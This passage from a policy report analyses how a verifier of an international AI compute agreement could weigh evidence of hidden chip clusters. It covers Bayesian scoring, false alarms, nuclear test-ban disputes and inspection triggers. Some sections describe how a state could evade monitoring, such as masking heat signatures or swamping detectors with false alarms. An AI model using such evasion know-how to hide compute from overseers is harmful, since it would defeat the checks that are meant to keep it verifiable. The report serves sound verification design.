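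Counting flags treats strong and weak evidence alike, though. With the invented rates, if only heat and attestation flag, the case counts as suspicious under the rule, although the probability of a hidden cluster is only 6%. If the only flag is a credible insider report, the probability is slightly higher, at 7%, but the rule isn't triggered. If the two flags come from records and insiders instead, the probability is 49%.

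The rule also counts a flag that only repeats another stream's evidence as a second flag, and it doesn't specify what to do when a stream is missing. For example, if a prover has not yet let the verifier speak to its staff, it is unclear whether the rule should become two out of three. A prover that knows the rule could also accept one flag as unavoidable and put all its effort into suppressing the others.

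Giving each stream a different number of points solves part of this. Suppose one point stands for a doubling of the odds. The worked case then looks like this:

| Stream | Points for a flag | Points for no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | +2.6 | −1.2 |
| Power and heat | +2.3 | −0.8 |
| Insider reports | +3.9 | −0.5 |
| Attestation | +1.0 | −0.1 |

A prior of 2% is worth −5.6 points, and a total of zero means that violation and compliance are equally likely. The flags from records and heat, together with clean attestation, bring the total to −0.8. This matches the 37% probability of violation, because adding points is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. States that distrust probabilities could negotiate the points instead and still get most of the benefit of Bayes' rule.

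The verifier can also use these methods together. It could list competing explanations to estimate the rates, combine the rates with Bayes' rule, and have a team like the IAEA's do the work and question the state. A fixed rule would be most useful at the start, to ensure that every case above a certain level gets a full review, whichever state it concerns.

### Priors are political

The choice of prior can decide a case. An American official might start with a 10% probability that China has a hidden cluster, while a Chinese official might start with 0.5%. The table shows the probability each would reach after seeing the same evidence.

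| Prior | Records and heat flag, attestation clean | Then insiders are silent | Or an insider makes a credible report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 9% | 68% |
| 2% | 37% | 29% | 90% |
| 10% | 76% | 69% | 98% |

After the two flags, one official thinks a violation is unlikely and the other thinks it probable, though both did the arithmetic correctly. A credible report brings their estimates closer together.

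Research cannot yet settle who is right. The AI Futures Project has modelled what a secret project could achieve under "Plan A", its scenario for an international deal on AI. According to a result quoted in a reader's comment below *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post says that many on the team had different intuitions about the subject. This estimate of what China could do also doesn't establish how likely it would be to try.

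The best reply is to keep the prior separate from the evidence. In the worked case, the verifier's experts could report that the findings are about 28 times as probable with a hidden cluster as without one. Each government would then apply its own prior, much as test-ban members draw their own conclusions from the data centre's bulletins. The experts could also publish results for a range of priors, as in the table.

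Governments that dislike stating a prior would still be using one. Someone who is 90% confident of a violation after seeing these two flags must have started with a prior of about 24%. Once that prior is written down, other states can ask for the reasons behind it. It would help if the parties agreed on a range of priors every year, before any particular case arose.

### The rates are unknown

No AI agreement like the reference case exists, so there is no record of violations from which to estimate how often each stream would detect one. Expert rankings are a poor substitute. For example, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks its 28 mechanisms by priority using an informal assessment of their costs and benefits.

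Nuclear treaties have the same problem after decades of practice. Baker's 2023 review, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, reports at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest monitoring systems, and those systems detected all of them. If there were three attempts, detecting all three would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detection probability as low as 37%. The count also excludes any violations that nobody discovered.

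*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) deals with this difficulty in arms control inspections. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how events and evidence affect one another, with a probability attached to each link. The paper notes that diplomats may understand such diagrams, but that data for the probabilities are hard to find. Its method lets analysts leave a probability unknown, state only what they are willing to assume about it, and calculate the highest and lowest answers those assumptions allow.

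In the worked case, suppose experts agree only that the likelihood ratio is between 3 and 10 for a records flag and between 2.5 and 8 for a heat flag. With the prior still at 2%, the probability of a hidden cluster is between 13% and 61%. If the prior could also be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, the range widens to between 3% and 89%, which is almost no answer. But that range accurately reflects how little the experts would know, which a single figure of 37% would conceal.

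Red-team trials can narrow the range. Suppose a team stages 20 diversions of chips and 12 of them show up in the records. The best estimate of the detection probability is 60%, but anything from 36% to 81% is consistent with the result. If the other rates are correct, the probability of a hidden cluster is then between 26% and 44%. That is much narrower than 13% to 61%, although it doesn't account for the uncertainty about heat.

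Measuring detection rates for small sites will take many trials. The satellite program that Koopmanschap and Barten describe missed all four of its sites below 10 MW, but a program that detected half of such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

### The prover adapts

Rates measured in trials may not hold if the prover changes its behaviour. A prover that learned how the heat survey worked might put its cooling equipment next to a factory and reduce the chance of a heat flag from 50% to 15%. The likelihood ratio for a flag would then fall from 5 to 1.5, and the probability in the worked case from 37% to 15%. A verifier that didn't know about the change would give too much weight to both a flag and the absence of one.

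The prover could instead raise the false-alarm rate. If it ran dozens of warm, harmless buildings, heat flags would become common even under compliance and would soon be very weak evidence of a violation. Reports can lose their value in the same way. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise, and argues that human sources will matter more as a result.

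Incentives also change. According to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, CNAS judged in late 2023 that the volume of smuggled chips was relatively low but expected it to grow. The United States had just tightened its export controls, which increased the reward for smuggling, and by 2024 journalists were finding widespread evidence of it. A prior based on the 2023 volume would have been out of date within about a year.

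So detection rates need an expiry date, and red teams need to keep inventing new methods of evasion. A cautious verifier would use the lowest detection rate measured against any competent red team. It could also change its methods at random, so the prover could not be sure which version it faced.

The prover's options are limited because it has to stay hidden while it adapts. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a concept from cryptography for this, the covert adversary, who will cheat only if the risk of being caught is low enough. Such an adversary cannot test every disguise on the real system, since each failed attempt might expose the whole project.

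### What a written judgment should contain

These replies work only if the verifier writes its reasoning down. A written judgment would let another team repeat the calculation. For the worked case, the document might contain the following:

| Part | What it might say |
|---|---|
| Claim | The state ran a hidden cluster of at least 10,000 chips between January and June |
| Prior | 2%, with results also given for 0.5% and 10%, and the reasons for that range |
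| Evidence | What each stream observed and when, including which streams were clean and which the verifier had not consulted |
| Rates | Both rates for each stream, with ranges, and whether each came from a trial, a calculation or an expert's opinion |
| Links | Any shared source, instrument or news report, and the correction made for it |
| Other explanations | Late deliveries, theft and a cryptocurrency mine, with the evidence for and against each |
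| Result | The findings are about 28 times as probable under violation; probability 37%, range 13% to 61% at the 2% prior |
| What would change it | An insider report, the missing chips turning up, or a fast power reading from the building |
| Dissent | One analyst is convinced the building is a cryptocurrency mine, gives the heat flag no weight, and estimates 10% |

The dissent belongs next to the main result, with its own number and reasons. If three analysts estimate 10%, 37% and 60%, their average is about 36%, and a reader who saw only the average would miss how much they disagreed. The reasons matter more than the numbers here, because a fast power reading could test the claim about the mine and settle much of the disagreement.

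Recording a dissent does not mean that anyone will act on it. The State Department's intelligence bureau put its disagreement about Iraq's nuclear programme into the 2002 assessment, but the majority view still prevailed. A rule could require whoever approves the judgment to answer each dissent in writing.

The verifier would probably need two versions of the document. The governments in the agreement would receive the full reasoning, while the public version would leave out the exact thresholds, which could help a prover stay just below them. Neither version should let the accused state identify an informant. Even a likelihood ratio of 15 listed beside a date might reveal who the informant was if only a few people visited the verifier that week.

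Over time, a record of these judgments would show whether the verifier's probabilities are reliable. About 30% of the cases it rated at 30% should turn out to be violations. Most real cases may never be settled, so much of the testing would have to use staged violations that the analysts assess without knowing they are staged. If the analysts rated most of those at 5%, the agreement's members would know to treat low ratings with caution.

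## False alarms and disputed signals

A verifier will have to act on its probability estimates long before it has enough settled cases to check their accuracy. If it waits for stronger evidence before acting, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more violations.

### Comparing the rules

The invented rates from the hidden-cluster example show how large the trade-off can be. Suppose each rate is the chance that a stream flags a given state during one year, and that the four streams are independent. If the verifier acts on any single flag, a violation escapes only when every stream misses it. The probability of that is

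0.40 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.13

The verifier therefore catches 87% of violations. But a compliant state's chance of getting through the year without a flag is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 75%, so the verifier raises a false alarm on 25% of compliant states. If it waits for two flags, false alarms fall to 2% and detections to 49%.

| The verifier acts on | Violations caught | Compliant states falsely flagged in a year | Share of alarms that are real, if 2% of states cheat |
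|---|---|---|---|
| Any one flag | 87% | 25% | 7% |
| Any two flags, or a credible insider report alone | 55% | 4% | 22% |
| Any two flags | 49% | 2% | 30% |
| Any three flags | 13% | 0.09% | 75% |

Requiring two flags instead of one removes about nine-tenths of the false alarms but loses slightly less than half of the detections. Requiring three would miss most violators.

Whether to act on one flag or wait for two depends on how common cheating is and how much harm each error does. If 2% of states cheat, acting on one flag is better only if a missed violation does at least about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 10% cheat, the threshold drops to about five times. Governments that estimate the rate of cheating differently may therefore want different rules even if they agree on how bad each error is.

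The verifier can also adjust its response to the strength of the evidence. It can ask a private question about a customs record on weak evidence, because the question does little harm if the suspicion is mistaken, but it needs much more evidence to make a public accusation.

### More states and sites, more alarms

False alarms would be rare in an agreement between two states, but they increase in proportion to the number of members. The largest figure below is the number of states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024.

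| Compliant states | False alarms a year, acting on one flag | False alarms a year, waiting for two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 190 | 47 | 4 |

False alarms also increase with the number of sites if the verifier applies the rule to each site separately. At the same rates, ten sites in each of 20 states would produce 49 false alarms a year under the one-flag rule and nearly five under the two-flag rule. To limit the whole system to one false alarm a decade, the verifier would need an annual false-alarm rate of 0.05% per site, which is lower than the three-flag rule achieves.

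Combining flags from different sites also raises the false alarm rate. If a state has ten buildings, each with a 10% chance of an innocent heat flag, the chance of at least one such flag is 65%. If the verifier counts a heat flag anywhere in the country as one of the two flags it requires, it will falsely flag 11% of compliant states instead of 2%. It can avoid much of this increase by requiring both flags to concern the same site, or roughly the same number of chips.

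### What false alarms cost

False alarms take up time that investigators need for real ones. Suppose a secretariat receives six alarms in a year, only one real, and has enough staff to investigate two. If all six look equally serious, it has a one-in-three chance of investigating the real one. The one-flag rule's detection rate then falls from 87% to 29%. The two-flag rule would do better, because the secretariat could probably investigate every alarm.

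A compliant state may also have to reveal secrets to clear itself. To explain an odd power reading, it might need to show which customer was using the chips, or what a military laboratory was simulating. It can't take that information back when the alarm turns out to be false. A state that expects to be asked for several such explanations a year may start to delay its answers, which will look suspicious.

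Repeated false alarms also damage trust in the verifier. Governments that have seen many may ignore a real warning. An accused government may decide it gains little from complying if others accuse it anyway. A government that wants to leave the agreement can use an unproven accusation as its excuse.

Nuclear test monitoring offers three useful cases: one that further evidence resolved, and two that remain in dispute.

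### The Kara Sea event of 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty less than a year earlier. US intelligence had also noticed activity at the site, and American officials suspected a test. They asked Russia for an explanation, and by the end of the month newspapers had reported their suspicion.

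Seismologists combined readings from several stations and placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University used recordings from a station in northern Finland to compare its waves with those of an earlier Soviet nuclear test. In Nature that October, they concluded that the event was an earthquake. Instruments on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen had also recorded a smaller event from the same area about four hours later, consistent with an aftershock.

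In November, the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site.

More seismic data resolved the case, the same kind of evidence that had raised the alarm. A simple rule requiring two flags would not have prevented the mistake, because the activity at the site and the seismic waves would have counted as two flags even though they came from different places and only coincided in time. Russia has acknowledged experiments at Novaya Zemlya that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so activity there was weak evidence of a test.

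### The Vela flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a very short flash, dims as the shock wave hides the fireball, and then brightens again for longer. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and other evidence had confirmed that every one came from an explosion. Even with that record, up to 7% of such signals could have some other cause, at 95% confidence.

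A White House panel led by Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the case in 1980. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors did not match each other as they had for earlier explosions. The panel thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight, but it could not rule out a nuclear explosion.

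The other streams of evidence disagreed:

| Evidence | What it suggested | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater sound | The US Naval Research Laboratory thought it fitted an explosion | The signals were faint and could have had other sources |
| A ripple in the upper atmosphere, recorded in Puerto Rico | Possibly an explosion | Natural disturbances cause similar ripples |
| Air samples collected by US aircraft | No explosion | The aircraft may have missed the debris |
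| Radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep | An explosion, according to a 2018 study by Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright | The researchers had to rely on old measurements |

No further evidence has settled the question for everyone, and no government has admitted to a test. Fresh fallout from the right area would probably have settled it. The iodine in the sheep loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so nobody can repeat the measurement.

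### The accusation over Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of muffling its tests to hide them. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test-ban treaty. China called the claim groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. In October 2025, President Trump had said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

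Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the same day that its network had detected no event at that time consistent with a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). He added that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

On 17 February, another US official, Christopher Yeaw, added that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, about 720 kilometres away, and that it was almost certainly a single explosion. In a second statement that day, the CTBTO said that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 GMT. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation could not tell from its data what had caused them.

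The two statements are compatible, because a signal can be strong enough to detect but too weak to identify, but they were easy to misread. Before the second statement came out, China's ambassador in Vienna cited the first as full proof that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the organisation had first reported no sign of an explosion and then, 11 days later, reported two events and their locations.

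NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, examined the signal independently. The waves that compress the ground were strong compared with those that shake it sideways, which is typical of an explosion. But earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one station has a good recording. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that a natural event was still possible (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

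The location is also uncertain. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. Stone (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* that an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity could produce two jolts in quick succession, but so could earthquakes. A collapse would not explain events 60 kilometres apart, but with so little data, seismologists can't be sure they were that far apart.

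### Could a cavity have hidden a larger test?

The American case depends on decoupling, or muffling an explosion in a large cavity. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated that the signal would correspond to an explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes without a cavity. Dando gave NPR a higher figure, perhaps tens of tonnes.

Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies on how much a cavity can muffle an explosion. The greatest reduction on record, in salt, was a factor of 70. In hard rock, the report expected a factor of 20 to 40. Applying these factors to NORSAR's estimate gives the following range:

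| Conditions | Explosion that would look like 3 tonnes | Explosion that would look like 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | 3 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 60 to 120 tonnes | 300 to 600 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | 210 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

The same signal could therefore come from a modest chemical explosion or from a nuclear test hundreds of times as powerful. Analysts also disagree about the geology. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the area suitable for decoupling because it is a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. A test in hard rock would be more difficult to muffle.

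Muffling could explain the weak signal, but so could a small earthquake, so the weakness isn't evidence of muffling. The same applies to other missing evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from March 2020 and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace. If analysts attribute every missing sign to concealment, no observation can count against the accusation, as happened with Iraq.

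### What a more sensitive search found

Kitov's reanalysis searched for anything the network's normal processing had missed from 21 to 23 June 2020 in an area somewhat larger than Spain. The official bulletin listed one event there in those three days, which Kitov considers too strong to be the alleged test. By matching new signals to those of 76 past events, the reanalysis found 30 candidates.

Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, which is afternoon and evening in western China. Kitov takes the timing as a hint that most came from open-pit mining and other industrial work. The alleged test, at 09:18, also falls in that period. The search found 12 candidates on 22 June and 12 on the day before, so by this measure the day of the alleged test was not unusual.

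Kitov's program produced the candidates automatically, and analysts have not reviewed them. The paper doesn't single out the two events at 09:18, so it neither supports nor undermines the American claim about them. It does show that a sensitive search could easily produce a coincidence. At the rate Kitov found during those busier hours, any given hour has about a 50% chance of containing at least one candidate in the area. A false tip that a test had taken place "around five o'clock" would therefore appear to match a candidate about half the time.

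### Evidence that could settle the dispute

No public evidence has settled the case. US officials have not announced finding any radioactive material from the alleged test, and Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether they had any other intelligence. Stone lists several kinds of evidence that could help, including intercepted conversations between weapons scientists and air samples from the US aircraft used to detect nuclear debris.

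Richards, who helped to resolve the Kara Sea case, told Stone that more seismic stations could settle this one. China has a large earthquake-monitoring network that should have recorded the events in more detail, but outsiders have little access to it. The US had already complained in a 2020 report that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM 2026). China could release the recordings voluntarily. An on-site inspection might also find a cavity, but the treaty does not yet allow one.

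In September 2026, the United States was holding quiet talks with China about its nuclear arsenal amid doubts over its compliance, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September, US scientists set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The experiment may improve the analysis of future signals and perhaps of the old recordings.

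### Publishing what the system can miss

In October 2025, Floyd said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) that the network "can and will detect" any nuclear test anywhere. By February he was qualifying that claim with the 500-tonne threshold, and he later said that his organisation was "way less confident" below it, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. A government relying on the first statement could reasonably have taken the absence of a detection as proof that no test had occurred.

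Even 500 tonnes is a simplification, because the network's sensitivity varies by location. Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4 around Lop Nur, and a magnitude 2.75 event produces waves about 18 times weaker than a magnitude 4 event. But Liang cites a 2020 report which found that recordings of past tests might let analysts detect new explosions at a known site down to a few tonnes. Muffling the explosion in a cavity would raise the threshold again.

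An AI verifier should publish a detection probability with the conditions under which it holds. To use invented figures, it might report that supply-chain records have a 60% chance of revealing a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips within a year, but only a 10% chance if the cluster has 1,000 chips or if a factory has falsified its yield. It should report results for disguised training separately, as Kimpson and colleagues do in their work on power meters.

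Without such figures, other governments can't tell how much a clean result should reassure them. Rounded figures for the whole system would be enough, and would help a prover much less than exact thresholds would.

### "Nothing seen" and "nothing there"

Governments can also use a detection threshold to interpret a lack of flags. In the invented example, the four streams have an 87% chance of producing at least one flag if there is a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. If they produce none, the probability of such a cluster falls from 2% to 0.3%. If the cluster had only 1,000 chips and the chance of a flag were 30%, barely above the 25% chance under compliance, a lack of flags would lower the probability only from 2% to 1.9%.

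The verifier's public statements should make this difference clear. "We found no sign of a cluster, and would probably have found one of 10,000 chips" is much more useful than "we found no sign of a violation". A third kind of statement, "we detected something, but it was too weak to identify", would cover the Lop Nur signal. If the CTBTO had used that wording in its first statement, the second would have been less surprising.

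### Keeping a record of normal activity

An unusual signal is easier to judge against a long record of ordinary ones. For example, *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur with older recordings and found that they looked more like those from past earthquakes in the region than those from past nuclear tests. The signal was much stronger than the one in 2020, but analysts still needed the old recordings.

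For AI, the equivalent would be several years of data on how often chips fail, how late deliveries arrive and how a site's power use changes with the weather. The verifier could also keep a list of cryptocurrency mines, smelters and other buildings likely to cause false alarms. When it adopts a more sensitive method, it should apply the method to ordinary weeks and sites as well as suspicious ones, as Kitov did with the days on either side of the alleged test. Otherwise, it could mistake better detection for an increase in suspicious activity.

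States could help by reporting harmless events before anyone asks about them. Under the test-ban treaty, they could voluntarily report chemical explosions above 300 tonnes. In an AI agreement, they might announce large chip deliveries, maintenance that will interrupt attestation, or tests of backup generators. The verifier could check each notice against the other streams of evidence, since the notice alone would not prove that the explanation was true.

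### Settling the rules before a dispute

The Lop Nur dispute is partly about what counts as a nuclear test. Rodgers and Bermudez say that the treaty lacks an agreed definition. Liang writes that all the countries that negotiated it understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. Even with that definition, seismometers can't detect the smallest forbidden tests, because the monitoring network's stated capability begins at about 500 tonnes. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty's other tools, including consultations and inspections, were meant to cover that gap.

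An AI agreement would have similar gaps if it banned training runs smaller than the verifier could detect. It would also need to define a run precisely, because a developer might train a model in several stages, or at several sites, and argue that each part was below the limit. The parties should settle such questions in advance.

They should also agree on what data a state must hand over when a signal is ambiguous, and on who makes the first public statement. The CTBTO made its two statements in response to media questions. An AI verifier could instead commit to publishing a short technical finding within a fixed time, listing every relevant signal it detected and every data stream that was not working.

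Finally, the parties need to keep the evidence long enough to check later accusations. The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after the alleged test, and Kitov could recheck the claim only because the network's recordings still existed. If a data centre deleted its power readings after a year, the verifier could not test a later allegation and a compliant operator could not disprove it.

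## When evidence should trigger an inspection

The hardest rule to settle in advance is probably what evidence can trigger an inspection and who can order one. Inspections that start too easily expose secrets and waste the inspectors' time, but a violator can clear the site if they start too late. On-site inspection was the last issue states resolved when they negotiated the test-ban treaty.

### The test-ban treaty's procedure

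Any member state may request an inspection in any other member's territory or in a place that no state controls, such as the high seas. Under the treaty (CTBTO, 2023), the only purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, to gather facts about who was responsible. The request can be based on data from the monitoring network, technical information from a state's own satellites and sensors, or both.

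States may use their own information only if they obtained it in a way consistent with international law. The treaty does not mention espionage, but the Arms Control Association's *CTB Treaty Executive Summary* gives it as an example of what this condition rules out. Russia read the condition the same way, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the negotiations. China and Pakistan had wanted to exclude national intelligence entirely, because only a few states can collect it. The United States called the issue a "treaty breaker". Its military and intelligence agencies had hinted that they would not certify the treaty as verifiable unless they could use their own evidence.

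This rule admits national evidence only if the evidence is "technical", so an AI agreement could not copy it unchanged. An engineer's account of a secret training run might not qualify, yet a credible insider report was the strongest single piece of evidence in the worked case of a suspected hidden cluster.

Before requesting an inspection, members should try to resolve their concern by asking the other state, which has 48 hours to answer. They may skip this step if they explain why in the request. In either case, the Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, asks the accused state for an explanation. The state answers while the Executive Council, a body of 51 members, is already considering the request. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty, describes this as a compromise between governments that wanted a full technical evaluation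 before any decision and others that feared the delay would let short-lived traces of an explosion disappear.

| Latest time after the request arrives | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | The Director-General informs the accused state |
| 24 hours | The Director-General informs all members |
| About 3 days | The accused state gives its explanation |
| 4 days | The Council votes |
| 6 days | Inspectors arrive in the country |
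| 9 days | Inspectors start work in the inspection area |

At least 30 Council members must vote in favour of an inspection. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but cannot vote. Inspectors report on their progress within 25 days of approval, then continue unless a majority of the Council votes to stop them. Drilling for radioactive samples requires a separate majority vote. An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can add up to 70 more.

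If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

### What the inspected state can protect

The inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, and no two points in it can be more than 50 kilometres apart. According to the treaty's protocol, also on the CTBTO website, the team can have up to 40 members, none of them from the accusing or accused state. The accusing state may send an observer. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their report.

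The inspected state can also protect secrets that have nothing to do with nuclear testing, under "managed access" rules. It can cover sensitive equipment, keep photographs of unrelated sites, and limit radiation detectors to showing whether particular kinds of radiation are present. It may also declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each, with a total area of up to 50 square kilometres. Inspectors can work up to the edge of these sites, and may ask to enter if they show that they cannot do the job from outside.

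The inspected state makes the final decision on access. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way, and the inspectors' report must describe how much access they had.

These rules suit a search of open country for signs of an underground explosion but would work badly for AI. A large data centre could fit inside one restricted site. Inspectors also have no right to enter buildings until the Council has let the inspection continue after the progress report, and by then a prover could have emptied the building. An inspection under an AI agreement could cover a much smaller area, but inspectors would need to get inside within hours.

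### Why nobody has used it

No state can request an inspection until 180 days after the treaty has been ratified by the last of the nine states whose ratification is still required. The nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. In the reference case, the United States could therefore accuse China of a test at Lop Nur but could not demand an inspection there.

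Experts have rehearsed the procedure instead. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes how American and Russian specialists worked through an imaginary inspection on paper in October 1998 at Snezhinsk, a Russian nuclear weapons centre. The CTBTO later held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Inspectors could practise there with real equipment, but the host countries had volunteered and had nothing to hide. Such exercises cannot show whether 30 governments would vote for an inspection, or how a guilty state would treat the inspectors.

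The Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) reported plans for another exercise in 2025 but found that the clarification procedure had received far less attention. This is a serious gap because most alarms probably have innocent causes, and a good answer could resolve many of them without an inspection.

### Approval by vote, or a vote to stop

The United States originally wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless a majority of the Council voted against it. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel feared that rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on military sites. They preferred a "green light" system, in which an inspection would need approval from two-thirds or three-quarters of the Council.

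France and Australia suggested that the rule for approving an inspection depend on the evidence. In Australia's version, a request with data from the international network would go ahead unless two-thirds of the Council objected, while a request based only on national intelligence would need two-thirds in favour. A similar rule could work well for AI. Evidence that both sides can check, such as a mismatch in a shared chip registry, could trigger an inspection more easily than a satellite image that only one side has seen.

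The chair's draft required a simple majority of 26 votes. China refused to sign without a higher threshold, and the United States eventually accepted 30.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, uses a red-light system for challenge inspections. When one member demands an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the Council's members, according to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*. In a council of 51, that would be 39 votes. If 25 members supported an inspection and 26 opposed it, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule but not under the test-ban rule.

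No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, which also led to no request. Rules that make an inspection easy to request are of little use if no government wants to make the accusation.

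Neither voting system would work in an agreement between two states. If both had to approve an inspection, the accused state could veto it, and if both had to agree to stop one, the accuser could always force it to go ahead. The United States and China would therefore need a different trigger, or a neutral person with the power to decide.

### Annual quotas and the dispute of 1963

A quota gives each side a fixed number of inspections a year. If the agreement doesn't require a reason for each one, a state can inspect without making an accusation, and the limit prevents constant harassment. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year concerned the size of such a quota.

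The value of those four extra inspections depended on the number of suspicious events. The following event counts are invented for illustration. If seismologists could not explain 70 events in a year and inspection sites were chosen from them at random, three inspections would give a 4% chance of visiting any particular one, and seven would give a 10% chance. With 14 unexplained events, the chances would be 21% and 50%. With only six, three inspections would be enough for a 50% chance. Better seismology could therefore have made up for fewer inspections by reducing the number of unexplained events.

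The same is true for AI. The stricter draft treaty described earlier allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. That could be enough if other evidence narrowed the search to 25 buildings, but not if 500 remained.

An annual quota is weak once the verifier has used its last inspection, because the prover then knows that nobody will visit until January. The verifier can save a few inspections, or the agreement can let it carry unused ones into the next year.

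### The case for automatic triggers

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose that measurements should be able to trigger an inspection without any government making an accusation. The article, published by Uppsala University, was written after a two-day research event in April and draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

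In the treaties studied, the parties to two-party agreements almost always inspect each other. Inspectors from an international body appear in 4.9% of the two-party cases and 47.4% of those with more parties. International bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. It would carry out inspections after an anomaly or at a member's request, and would also visit the largest facilities routinely. A serious enough anomaly in computing use would trigger an inspection automatically because, they argue, states tend not to request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful ally.

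The database supports the case for an inspectorate better than the case for an automatic trigger. Its figures describe what negotiators agreed to, not which inspections worked, and none of the three main findings concerns triggers. The argument for automatic triggers is based on the fact that states have failed to use challenge inspections, and the article gives no example of a treaty in which a measurement alone has started an inspection.

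The article also overstates how new it would be for a larger AI treaty to forbid interference with other states' satellites and sensors. It calls such protection "novel" because all ten clauses of this kind in the database come from two-party treaties. The test-ban treaty, which is open to all states but not yet in force, already contains a similar clause.

| Trigger | Who starts the inspection | Main strength | Main weakness |
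|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by vote | A majority of a council | Hard to abuse | A violator's allies can block it |
| Inspection unless a vote stops it | One member | Fast | A government has to make the accusation |
| Annual quota | Either side | Can work without an accusation | The inspections can run out |
| Automatic | A measurement above an agreed limit | No government has to act | A prover can game or swamp it |

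### How a prover could defeat an automatic trigger

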